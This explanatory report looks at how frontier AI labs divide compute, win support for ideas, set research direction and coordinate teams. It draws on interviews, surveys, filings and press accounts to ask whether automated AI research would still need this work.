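# Social and organizational work inside frontier AI labs, and whether automated research would need it

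## What people in a frontier AI lab do besides the research itself

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the best current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. In the technical part of the research, people come up with ideas for better models, write code to test them, run the experiments and study the results. A lab also needs people to do social and organizational work. They decide whose experiments get the computer chips, argue for ideas that colleagues doubt, choose what the next model should be good at, and keep many simultaneous changes from breaking each other.

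The distinction now matters in practice because labs hand much of the technical work to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing code, running it and responding to errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026. Automated AI research would go further, with AI systems doing most or all of the work that human researchers and engineers do now. Whether it would also have to include the arguing and allocating depends on what purpose they serve.

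### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher wants to change a language model's attention, the mechanism that relates each word in a text to the others. Standard attention compares every word with every other word, so the computation it needs grows steeply as texts get longer. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons. The researcher thinks a new way of choosing which ones to skip would reduce the computation without making the model worse.

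What happens next varies between labs, which say little about it. One useful account is *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects. Its author worked on Tülu 3, an open model that the research institute Ai2 released in November 2024, and also spoke off the record with leaders at frontier labs. The essay's figures come from Tülu 3, a much smaller project than a frontier model, so they are a better guide to proportions than to absolute sizes.

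The researcher first tests the idea in a small experiment, training one small model with the new attention mechanism and one without it, then comparing them. Each is a training run, a continuous job in which a model learns from data. Runs last from hours on a few chips to months on many thousands. About 80% of the Tülu 3 experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), typically on 8 or 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips for less than a day. A job of that size probably needs only informal approval from a manager. The main constraint is the researcher's time, and the only people who need to know are the few colleagues who might otherwise try the same idea.

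If the small model does well, the researcher wants to test a larger one, because a trick that works at small scale can fail at large scale. That test needs more compute, meaning processing time on AI chips, which the lab has to divide among experiments, training and serving users. About 19% of the Tülu 3 experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model, normally on 32 or 64 chips for two to three days. The biggest of those jobs took at least 24 times the chip time of an eight-chip job that finished within a day. Only a handful of runs used a 405-billion-parameter model, on 256 chips each. So the researcher has to persuade whoever allocates the chips, and the people waiting for the same chips have to know when the job will finish.

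If the larger test also succeeds, the idea reaches the integration decision, where the lab chooses which proposed changes go into its next main model. Other teams have also proposed changes to the data, architecture or training software, and two changes that each help alone may clash when combined. A small group makes the final choices about architecture and data. According to Interconnects, it seems impossible to enlarge that group the way a lab can enlarge its data collection or testing. Big pretraining runs happen only a few times a year, so an idea that misses one may wait months. If the sparse attention idea is accepted, the engineers who keep the training software fast and the people who will run the finished model for users need to know at once.

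Sometimes a lab cannot get evidence for a method before committing to it, because the method shows its value only at a scale where a test costs nearly as much as the full project. If the lab goes ahead anyway, it is making a research bet, which means committing a lot of compute and people to an approach before the evidence can show that it will work.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Pistillo and colleagues count approving a costly pretraining run among the consequential "go/no-go" decisions, which have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they turn out wrong, and they find that people still make these decisions. The run occupies a large block of chips while engineers watch for failing hardware and signs that learning is going wrong. Everyone whose experiments lost chips to the run wants to know when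 it will end, and the teams that take over the model afterwards need to know what they will receive.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape the pretrained model's skills and behaviour. These include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Improvements can be added almost continuously, without waiting for next year's run, but more groups influence the result. One team may work on training methods while others handle the model's character or its versions for software developers. The Tülu 3 team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of a model, against roughly ten target tests; a frontier lab has hundreds of targets. A change that raises one score can lower another, so the people responsible for different skills have to agree on which losses they will accept, which can be as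 hard as getting chips.

Releasing a model needs the most senior approval. Pistillo and colleagues place such decisions with chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and the officers who oversee a company's policy on scaling up its models. Time is short by this stage because further safety testing delays customers' access to the model. Someone also has to tell testers, product teams and customers what has changed, and laws in California and New York require safety documents from the developer.

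### The four kinds of work

Social and organizational work in a frontier AI lab includes four activities. Dividing compute means deciding who gets how much processing time, when, and for what. Winning support means persuading the people who control chips, staff or what goes into the main model to back an idea, often before anyone can prove it works. Setting direction means choosing which problems the lab works on and which research bets it makes. Coordinating teams means combining many groups' work into one model and making sure people hear in time about changes that affect them.

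A single conversation can involve all four of these activities. When a team lead grants the attention researcher 64 chips for three days, the lead divides compute, accepts the researcher's case, puts reducing the compute needed for long texts ahead of some other goal, and then has to warn the colleague whose job moves down the queue. The four are still worth distinguishing because automation could affect them differently. Chips would stay scarce whoever did the research, but reluctance to drop a pet project might not persist if AI replaced the colleague.

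### What researchers told Epoch AI in 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on one-hour interviews in which David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked eight people what their work consists of. He looked for researchers or engineers who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and who had worked on training methods, enhancements to trained models or the development of large models. He found them through their publications, existing professional connections and referrals. Three worked, or had recently worked, in large industry labs, two came from open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up.

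That group is too small and mixed to support percentages about frontier labs. Only two of the eight described their jobs as mainly management, so the people who do most of the allocating and deciding are barely represented. Their answers are also dated, though the descriptions of the work have held up better than the forecasts. Six of the eight mostly expected AI to assist them over the following five years without fully automating any significant task, but by late 2026 Claude was writing nearly all of Anthropic's new code.

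The interviewees' tasks fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. Owen's diagram of the research workflow shows only the first four. The other two are in an appendix, although six of the eight interviewees discussed the importance of communication. Most communication was informal talk and messages within a project, and papers and documentation were somewhat of an afterthought. One interviewee had to keep up with messages because unanswered questions were holding up ongoing projects. Another remarked that much of the work is communication between people, and that few projects set out to build an automated manager.

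In the interviews, compute allocation came up as one example of organizing large training jobs, which was itself part of running experiments. Only two interviewees described this organizing as a separate task, and both found it a serious burden. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it. One of the two, who had spent at least a month testing variants of sparse attention, kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments with a timetable for each. That interviewee was describing how to fit jobs into a schedule. The interviews contain little about how teams compete over how much compute each should get, which is the part of allocation that would matter most in a frontier lab.

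Six of the eight interviewees called planning and creating hypotheses extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. Owen does not estimate how much, because planning overlaps with reading and experiment design. Most of the time went to engineering. All eight described coding and debugging as important and time-consuming, and one estimated that debugging takes perhaps 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure.

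### Why hours are a poor measure

The hours spent on engineering overstate how much of the job a system would do by automating engineering. Owen's interviewees spend most of their time on engineering and little on planning, but an hour of planning can matter more to the result. One of them stressed that the choice of topic affects the whole project, so months of good engineering on an uninteresting topic produce little of value. Likewise, a meeting of an hour or two about integration can determine what thousands of chips do for months.

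Records of working time can also understate the importance of communication. A reply that takes two minutes to write may unblock a colleague who has been stuck since the day before. The record would show two minutes of communication, and the colleague's lost day would probably be listed as research.

Faster engineering also increases the share of a project's time that goes to social and organizational work. Suppose that planning, persuading and coordinating take 10 hours of a 100-hour project, and that AI agents then do the other 90 hours of work in 9. The project now takes 19 hours, and the unchanged 10 make up more than half of it. Even if the engineering took no time, the project could run only ten times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Pistillo and colleagues apply it to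 the labs, and they quote a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. This shows that a small amount of human work can hold up a large amount of machine work, but the 80% doesn't measure social work, because some of that input is surely just checking code.

### Newer evidence on how lab staff spend their time

There appears to be no published breakdown from 2025 or 2026 of how frontier-lab staff spend their time, though a lab may well have one internally. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies start collecting this data with software that would sort what appears on researchers' screens into categories such as "meetings and collaboration". Someone would first have to build the software and settle the privacy questions. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that time is an imperfect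 indicator of output and misses mental effort, and that a screen tracker would not record someone thinking about a problem at home.

Other recent surveys cover related topics. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much more value they create with AI tools. That question doesn't measure how they divide their working week, and academics, doctoral students, founders and managers make up a large part of the sample. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* covers how staff say Claude changes the time they spend on tasks. Nearly all of the eleven uses it lists are about software. The last is high-level design and planning, and none covers meetings or obtaining compute.

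*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI model from a team with contacts at Fudan University, is the closest thing to a record of real model development. The team reviewed 769 task records from 56 of its own participants. The report is not a time-use study of a frontier lab, because the team built on an existing model from the Chinese company Z.ai, skipped the costly first stage of development, and counted tasks rather than hours. It is useful because it distinguishes who proposed an option from who chose it. In 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters, AI proposed the option and a person chose it. People made the final choice in 85.5% of all decisions about methods and parameters, and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope.

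*Atria Dawn* also reports what got stuck work moving again. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76% moved forward through human help. The most common kind of help, at 35.2% of all 588 tasks, was adding context or clarifying what the task required. An agent's context is the text and other information it has in view while it works, and a person who knows what another team decided last week can add information the agent lacks. Coordination was a separate category, and participants rated 40% of its tasks infeasible without AI, the highest share for any category. That figure deserves little weight because every figure in the category's row is a multiple of ten per cent, which suggests very few tasks.

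By late 2026, agents were writing the code and many of the proposals, while people still chose the goals, filled in missing context and approved the expensive runs. The social and organizational work may be the hard part left to automate, in which case an AI system would have to learn to bargain for chips, make a case and keep others informed before it could take over the research. But some of this work may exist only because many people, with their own careers and partial knowledge, have to act together, so a lab that automates its research might be able to remove that work.

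## How computing power is divided among projects

A lab divides its computing power in several stages. It first decides how many chips serve customers and how many go to research. It then splits the research chips among large programmes, such as pretraining or video generation, and each programme splits its share among projects. When a researcher asks a team lead for 64 chips for three days, the lead can offer only what remains. On a busy day, granting the request means taking chips from somebody else's experiment.

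Outsiders probably know more about how OpenAI allocates computing power than about how other labs do, thanks to interviews with its executives and press reports based on accounts from its staff. Neither group is neutral, because the executives describe how allocation is supposed to work and many of the complaints come from people who were refused chips.

### Research against products

The first decision is how to split compute between serving customers and making better models. The clearest view of it comes from the accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 in preparation for selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The company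 also says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. Many of the chips it uses for research could therefore have been earning money.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of the 2026 total. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The equivalent share was about 52% a year earlier, so it rose even as revenue grew fourteenfold.

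That choice costs the company a lot of income in the short run. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the half-year, nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. Another dollar spent on serving would probably have earned less than that average, and some chips are better suited to research or to serving. Even so, a company trying only to maximize this year's income would presumably have moved some compute from research to serving customers.

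The best figures for OpenAI are estimates for 2024. Epoch AI puts the company's research and development compute that year at around $5 billion, and Longterm Wiki, which summarizes the same work, adds $2 billion for inference, meaning running finished models for users. OpenAI spent about $500 million, or 10% of the research and development compute, on final training runs for the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at increasing scale, synthetic data (training material that a model generates), basic research and other development work.

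The 10% figure depends partly on what Epoch AI counted. Its original analysis explains that it included only the run that produced the released version of each model and left out the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. A lab might reasonably count these runs as part of the main run, which would raise the share.

The spending totals are also uncertain, because they come from press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Amortizing spreads a cost over the years in which the buyer uses the asset, so the actual outlay on research was probably more than $1 billion. That may be why Epoch's $5 billion is higher than the $4 billion reported for training and research compute. In a later note, Epoch AI warns that the figures are based on The Information's projections of OpenAI's spending and that the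 meaning of the two categories isn't entirely clear.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Epoch AI, Longterm Wiki | Tom's Hardware | Tom's Hardware |
| All compute | about $7 billion | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving users | about $2 billion | $1.02 billion, plus up to $0.12 billion for free access | $2.38 billion, plus up to $0.64 billion for free access |
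| Research and development | about $5 billion | at least $1.20 billion, including internal use | at least $5.93 billion, including internal use |
| Final training runs alone | about $0.5 billion | not separated | not separated |

The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic's research figure includes daily use of Claude by staff and agents and does not show how much went to final training runs. But both companies appear to have used around two-thirds or more of their compute for something other than serving users, at least in the latest period for each. Epoch AI says that other labs also use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

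Final training runs get most of the public attention, but on Epoch's numbers, OpenAI had about nine times as much research compute for everything else as for those runs. Much of that went to experiments that somebody had to choose, size and schedule, so allocating compute took many decisions rather than one big one every year or so.

### Large programmes

Within research and products, a lab has to choose which large programmes to support at all. OpenAI made one unusually visible choice in early 2026, when it shut down its video generator, Sora. Greg Brockman, the company's president, explained the decision in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April interview published by Kantrowitz. OpenAI's top two applications were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and he said the company would not have enough compute even for those.

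Shared technology, as well as popularity, affected which projects OpenAI kept. Brockman described Sora as a different branch of technology from the GPT series, the language models behind ChatGPT. Image generation, which OpenAI kept, runs on the GPT architecture, so an improvement to the shared models or their training software can help image generation, coding and conversation together. Sora needed separate work and chips. OpenAI continued some of the Sora research for use in robotics.

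The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a republished Financial Times article that drew on ten current and former employees, gives the view of researchers who received less computing power. Researchers at OpenAI had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to validate their research. Teams working on Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. DT Next's *High-wire act* reported that by April OpenAI was cutting projects it regarded as "side quests" and concentrating on products such as coding tools for businesses.

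Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the suggestion that the company had turned away from long-term work. He said that foundational research still took the majority of its compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. His statement about the purpose of the research and the researchers' complaints about which kind of model it used could both be accurate, because a lab can spend most of its compute on basic questions about language models while refusing nearly everyone who wants to study something else. The shortage of compute also contributed to a dispute between Jerry Tworek, the departing research vice-president, and OpenAI's leadership, who disagreed about how to judge a long-term idea.

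The complaint about receiving too little deserves attention because experiments often need a minimum amount of compute to be informative. Suppose an effect shows up only in an experiment on 256 chips. A manager who offers 64 as a compromise uses up those chips and will probably learn nothing. It would be better to refuse the request, or to refuse three others and grant this one in full. A lab that divides its chips evenly to keep everybody reasonably happy can end up with many experiments too small to answer their questions.

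Buying more chips doesn't seem to have made it easier to decide how to use them. Epoch AI says that OpenAI committed to spending approximately $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget and seven times the estimate for 2024. Brockman said that the pain of deciding how to allocate compute "goes up, not down, over time", because almost every mathematically sound idea now gives fairly good results if someone puts enough work and compute into it. When few ideas worked, failure eliminated most of them. A lab with many workable ideas has to turn down good ones, and AI systems that produced still more would lengthen the queue for compute.

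### Projects inside a programme

Chen described the next level down in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), a June interview on the Latent Space podcast. OpenAI's research has three main organizations, one for pretraining, one for reinforcement learning, and one for post-training and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The leaders tie roughly three to five bets from each organization into the main research roadmap and give them large blocks of compute. That would be nine to fifteen bets in total if Chen was counting the same three organizations.

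Managers also receive flexible pools of compute, which they can use for projects they believe in or to adjust the allocations set by senior leaders. Chen said he wanted to direct compute more than before without micromanaging his managers. The sparse attention researcher's 64 chips could presumably come from such a pool without senior approval. A test on several thousand chips would probably need to be one of the main bets, or need an executive willing to make room for it.

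The number of projects helps explain why the leaders delegate. Chen's interviewer said he had heard that OpenAI reviews about 300 research projects every one to two months, and Chen answered without disputing the figure. At one hour per project, 300 projects would take one person seven and a half 40-hour weeks, so the next review would be due at about the time the first one finished. Leaders can compare a dozen large projects carefully, but for hundreds of smaller ones they have to rely on managers or very brief summaries.

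These reviews also influence the lab's direction. Chen said that the high-level roadmap should stay stable because people need something to work towards, while the order of the work and the resources behind each part can change. To divide the compute, leaders have to ask whether the chips and the people are still assigned to the most important problems. A team could learn from its new allocation that its work had become less important, even if the roadmap hadn't changed.

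OpenAI had a somewhat similar arrangement in 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the company reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told one team that its flex requests had been denied. Others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, also took part in those decisions.

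OpenAI's leadership has changed since then. Parekh (August 2026), citing The Verge in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman*, wrote that Brockman was running day-to-day operations while Sam Altman remained chief executive. Because of such changes, a researcher may have to find out again after a year which executive to ask.

### Reassigning chips from day to day

A budget sets how much compute a team may use, but somebody still has to find chips for each job. Experiments finish early or crash, hardware fails, and a promising result can make a follow-up urgent that nobody could have anticipated when setting the budget.

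Chips are also less interchangeable than a budget implies. A large training job needs chips that can exchange data quickly, so 1,000 free chips scattered over several data centres may be no use to it. Suppose a team wants 1,000 chips in one place, and the small jobs now running on them will finish at an even rate over the next two days. If the operator keeps each chip free once its job ends, the chips will sit idle for an average of one day each, and the lab will lose 1,000 chip-days before the large job begins. If the operator instead gives each freed chip to a new small job, the large job may never begin.

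Scheduling software can reduce the waste by filling the gaps with jobs short enough to finish in time. It can also apply priority rules, which a lab could make much more automatic. But the software has to be given a ranking, and when two urgent jobs cannot both run, a person usually has to decide which is more important.

### Google Brain's credit market

Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups before 2023, used a very different system. David Luan, who led Google's language-model work for about a year after being vice-president of engineering at OpenAI, described it in a 2024 podcast interview excerpted in Chartable's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. In this "Brain Credit Marketplace", each researcher had credits to spend on chips, whose price depended on supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince some 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work.

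A market like this spares executives from judging hundreds of proposals and lets researchers test unfashionable ideas without permission. The price also makes people consider whether an experiment is worth running when chips are scarce. If good research consisted of many small, independent projects, it might be hard to design a better system.

The same market can leave a large project without enough chips. In a hypothetical example, twenty researchers each hold enough credits for 5% of the chips, and each has a small project worth 1 to the researcher and 1 to the lab. A joint project would need all the chips and be worth 30 to the lab. Because most of the value would go to the lab, the researchers would get only 10 between them in recognition and career benefits. Split equally, that is 0.5 each, less than the 1 each would get from a small project. So they all keep their small projects, and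 the lab gets 20 instead of 30.

Trading doesn't solve the problem, because the leader of the joint job would have to offer each researcher at least 1, or 20 in total, but has only 10. The lab could fix this by rewarding the participants with the full 30, which would give them 1.5 each. Even then, once nineteen people have agreed to join for 1 each, the twentieth knows that the job cannot run without the last 5% of the chips and can demand up to 11. If several people try to be the twentieth, the deal may fail.

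Both failures come from the researchers' separate interests. Twenty AI agents that cared only about the value to the lab would hand over their chips as soon as they believed the figure of 30, without anyone having to win them over or compensate them. They would face the same shortage of chips, though, and would still need to know whether the figure was correct.

Luan blamed the credit market for Google's failure to build a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, before OpenAI did. He thought Google should have given half of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, to Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who already wanted to train a trillion-parameter model. Luan was at OpenAI during that race and saw Google's system from the inside only afterwards, so his description of the market is more reliable than his confidence that OpenAI would have lost if Google hadn't used it.

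### Pooling compute at Google

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was more cautious when asked about the market in an interview for *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 podcast from Latent Space. He said he would "somewhat agree" with the criticism, then described a larger problem, which was that Google was dividing its best people as well as its chips among separate efforts. Brain and the wider Google Research division were working on language models, other groups there were working on multimodal models (which handle images and other material as well as text), and DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014, had its own models of both kinds.

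Dean wrote a one-page memo that called this stupid and proposed a single effort to train one multimodal model. That effort became Gemini. Google's parent company, Alphabet, merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023. The following year, Dean told Fortune that the merger let the company "pool the compute" for one large project (Goldman 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*).

Dean's account suggests that the credit market was only part of the explanation. If Brain had abolished its credits and put one person in charge of its chips, DeepMind would still have trained separate models on its own share. To end that duplication, someone with authority over both groups had to choose one project, and some capable people had to give up leading their own.

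### What a central allocator can get wrong

In the example of the twenty researchers, a chief scientist could take all their chips for the joint job. Compared with the small projects, the lab would gain 10 if the job is worth 30, lose 10 if it is worth 10, and lose 20 if it fails completely. If the only possible results are 30 and nothing, the chief scientist has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to do better than leaving everyone alone.

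The estimate is likely to be too high. People who want a lot of compute tend to believe in their projects, and they know that they are less likely to get it if they make modest claims. Even if every proposal is honest, some estimates will be too high and others too low by chance, and a leader who picks the highest out of 300 will tend to pick one that is too high.

A good trial can make a risky joint job worth pursuing. Suppose the joint job has an even chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worthless. Committing to it immediately yields 15 on average, less than the 20 from the small projects. Now suppose two researchers first give up their projects, losing 2 in value, to run a trial that would reveal whether the joint job works. Half the time the lab goes ahead and gets 30, and half the time it returns to the small projects and gets 20. The average is 25, or 23 after subtracting the 2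 lost, which is more than the small projects alone would yield.

This kind of calculation could help explain why so much of OpenAI's compute went to experiments in 2024, since spending a lot on trials is sensible when a mistaken full-scale run is expensive. The calculation no longer applies if a trial can't predict what will happen at full scale. Someone then has to decide whether to go ahead with the same odds of success as before the trial.

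OpenAI's mix of large directed allocations and flexible pools gives some protection against both concentrating computing power too much and spreading it too thinly. If the chief scientist leaves 20% of the chips in a flexible pool, four of the twenty researchers can keep working on ideas that the leadership may have underrated. The joint job then has to run on the other 80%, if it can. If speed falls in proportion, a 60-day run would take 75 days. A lab in a close race may consider that 15-day delay worse than giving up the four small projects.

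A lab could also drop the approval step. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, reportedly lets researchers use chips without asking permission, although it is unclear what happens when they want more than the lab has. Open access should help strange new ideas, since nobody has to defend one before trying it. It would do little for the joint job in the example, because twenty researchers free to start experiments would soon occupy all the chips, and someone would still have to free them for the joint job. The practice probably depends on spare capacity or on researchers holding back out of consideration for colleagues. AI agents that could launch experiments around the clock would quickly use up spare capacity unless somebody limited them.

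### What happened to the Superalignment team's 20%

A lab can also promise compute in advance to protect work that might lose out in the ordinary competition. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Kahn interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

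One of these people said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. Under the last reading, a tiny allocation in the first year would technically have been consistent with the promise, but the team was disbanded before the fourth year.

The phrase "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute later doubled, 20% of the old amount would be 10% of the new total, and 5% would be 2.5%. A fixed number of chip-hours in each quarter's budget would have been a more dependable promise for the team.

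In practice the team depended on the same quarterly budget and flex requests as everyone else. Kahn's sources said OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, even though its total was far below 20%. The team still published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

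OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's requests for comment, but Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike's posts. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and argued for rigorous testing of the models under development. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes don't address the 20%. The evidence for the shortfall therefore comes mainly from anonymous people who knew the team's work, and Leike has publicly supported them on the general problem. They may have been disappointed or angry, but they agree on the main point, and that is hard to dismiss.

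Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive and then stopped coming to work. Another said that the shortage had existed from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to persuade executives to provide the compute the company had publicly promised.

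## How a lab decides which ideas to back

A researcher without Sutskever's standing usually has to start with evidence from a small experiment. The researcher uses it to win over a few colleagues and a technical lead, then uses their support to convince the people who control the chips to allow a larger test. Leaders can commit people and chips to a research bet that no small experiment can settle, but they still have to convince the researchers.

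### Building a case from below

If the sparse attention researcher's first small comparison looks good, colleagues will ask whether the researcher tuned the standard model as carefully as the new one, and whether the saving holds for longer texts. One may offer to write faster code for sparse attention. A technical lead who finds the answers convincing can supply the chips for a bigger test and later argue for the change when the lab decides whether to integrate it.

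Chen said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that OpenAI's leaders like it when a researcher proves them wrong with "cold hard evidence". He added that many core parts of the company's roadmap began as ideas that some researcher strongly believed in but no leader was pushing.

*Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), a podcast interview with OpenAI's chief scientist and a technical fellow, gives an early example. Before the first GPT model, the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford was studying models that learn from sequences of text, which Pachocki says was a niche direction at the time. Radford, Sutskever and a colleague trained a network on many reviews and found that it had learned to tell positive ones from negative ones, although nobody had labelled them. According to Pachocki, discussion of language models had mostly been about grammar until then, and this result suggested that a model could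 pick up meaning just by modelling text. Sutskever, one of the lab's leaders, was already working on the idea with Radford, so Radford didn't have to win over a sceptical leader.

People can still disagree about an idea after it does well in a small test. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, of which ten would improve the main model, and a small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Eight good ideas and 18 bad ones pass. An idea that passes has a 31% chance of working, up from 10%, so most of the ideas that pass will still fail in larger tests.

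Suppose each researcher runs five versions of the test and shows colleagues only the best. If the versions are independent, a bad idea passes about 67% of the time and a good one almost always. About 70 ideas pass, and only 14% of them would work. The graph the technical lead sees could look identical whether the researcher ran one version or five. The lead may find out that the idea's chances are less than half of what they seemed by asking how many versions the researcher tried.

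Pachocki and Chen described a similar trap in a joint interview, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). They said many people go out of their way to prove that an idea works. They thought a researcher should believe in an idea enough to pursue it for years, but be honest about its progress.

### What persuasion is for

In the December 2025 podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen put OpenAI's core research staff at about 500 people. In a group that size, most people probably hear about an experiment from someone who is arguing for it. Arguing spreads the evidence and gives others a chance to find fault with it.

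A lab can make that checking more reliable by separating the team that writes tests for a model from the teams that train it. Chen likes this arrangement because the people who would benefit from a high score don't write the tests. Even then, he said, getting everybody to agree on which tests matter takes a lot of preparation.

A proposal also needs people who are willing to work on it. A new attention mechanism, for example, may need someone who can write very fast chip software, and who may already have months of other work. A manager can order that specialist to help, but a specialist who thinks the idea is hopeless is unlikely to spend an evening working out why the code runs slowly.

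Fixes that take little time and compute can avoid much of this. Pachocki and Sidor used to look for problems that fell between teams, or that were hard to convince colleagues to take seriously. One was that the batches of text OpenAI trained its models on weren't quite independent samples of the data, as the mathematics of training assumes. The two spent a few days designing a fix and a few more building it, without winning the argument first, and found a modest improvement. They would have had to persuade someone if the fix had needed thousands of chips for a month.

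People also need to know who will get credit. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said a manager sometimes has to ask a talented person to hand a treasured project to someone else, or to share a breakthrough the person could have reached alone, because two or three people would get there faster. He blamed some of the difficulty on academia, where the first and last names on a paper get nearly all the recognition. OpenAI tried listing itself as first author on some papers so that nobody could fight over the position. McGrew said this worked for a time but didn't always make sense.

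Arguments about credit affect whether researchers share evidence with the rest of their lab. Chen worked in high-frequency trading before he joined OpenAI. He recalled that colleagues there didn't trust each other much, and that traders instinctively kept discoveries from as many people as possible because their worth depended on what they knew. A researcher who expects a more senior colleague to take over a promising result has the same reason to keep quiet about it.

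### Betting from above

Some promising ideas would never get from small experiments to large tests, because their early results are bad for reasons that have little to do with the idea. Pachocki explained that neural networks often learn even when the code that trains them contains a mistake. The program doesn't crash, and the only sign of the mistake may be a slightly disappointing score. He and Chen said that a silly bug can stay in the software for months and invalidate every experiment without anyone knowing.

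A failed experiment is weak evidence against an approach, because bugs and wrong details can make a sound approach fail. Suppose leaders think an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and that each attempt at a sound approach has a 25% chance of working. After three failures, the chance that the approach is sound is still about 30%, so it makes sense to continue if success would be valuable enough. After ten failures the chance is about 5%, and the leaders need a better reason to continue than their own conviction.

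A technical lead with a fixed pool of chips and a review every month or two would find it hard to defend three failures in a row, but a chief scientist can defend them for longer. Even so, ordering people onto a project doesn't supply the ideas it needs, so leaders still have to explain why researchers should leave work that is going well. Chen said that OpenAI's research managers are often the people who did the best research, and that staff give a lot of weight to what these managers are excited about.

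### How OpenAI came to back reasoning models

OpenAI's best-known recent bet of this kind led to o1, its first reasoning model, released in preview in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make those steps useful. The method relies on test-time compute, which is the processing a model does while answering a question rather than during training.

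McGrew traced the idea to 2020, when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3 and was starting to experiment with test-time compute. He said the company really began developing reasoning in 2021, after the group that founded Anthropic had left. He argued that a person can multiply two five-digit numbers with a scratch pad but not instantly, and GPT-3 had nothing like a scratch pad. Most published writing contains people's conclusions without the thinking that led to them, so more pretraining was unlikely to supply a scratch pad, and the model would have to learn for itself how to think.

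There was some early evidence for this. Published work had suggested that models do better when they work step by step. Noam Brown pointed to another clue from game-playing programs in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview soon after the release. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, took about 30 seconds over a move, and without that time it was noticeably worse than the best humans. But AlphaGo's search method didn't work for poker, which Brown had studied earlier, let alone for questions in general. None of this showed that anyone could train a language model to reason about whatever a user asked.

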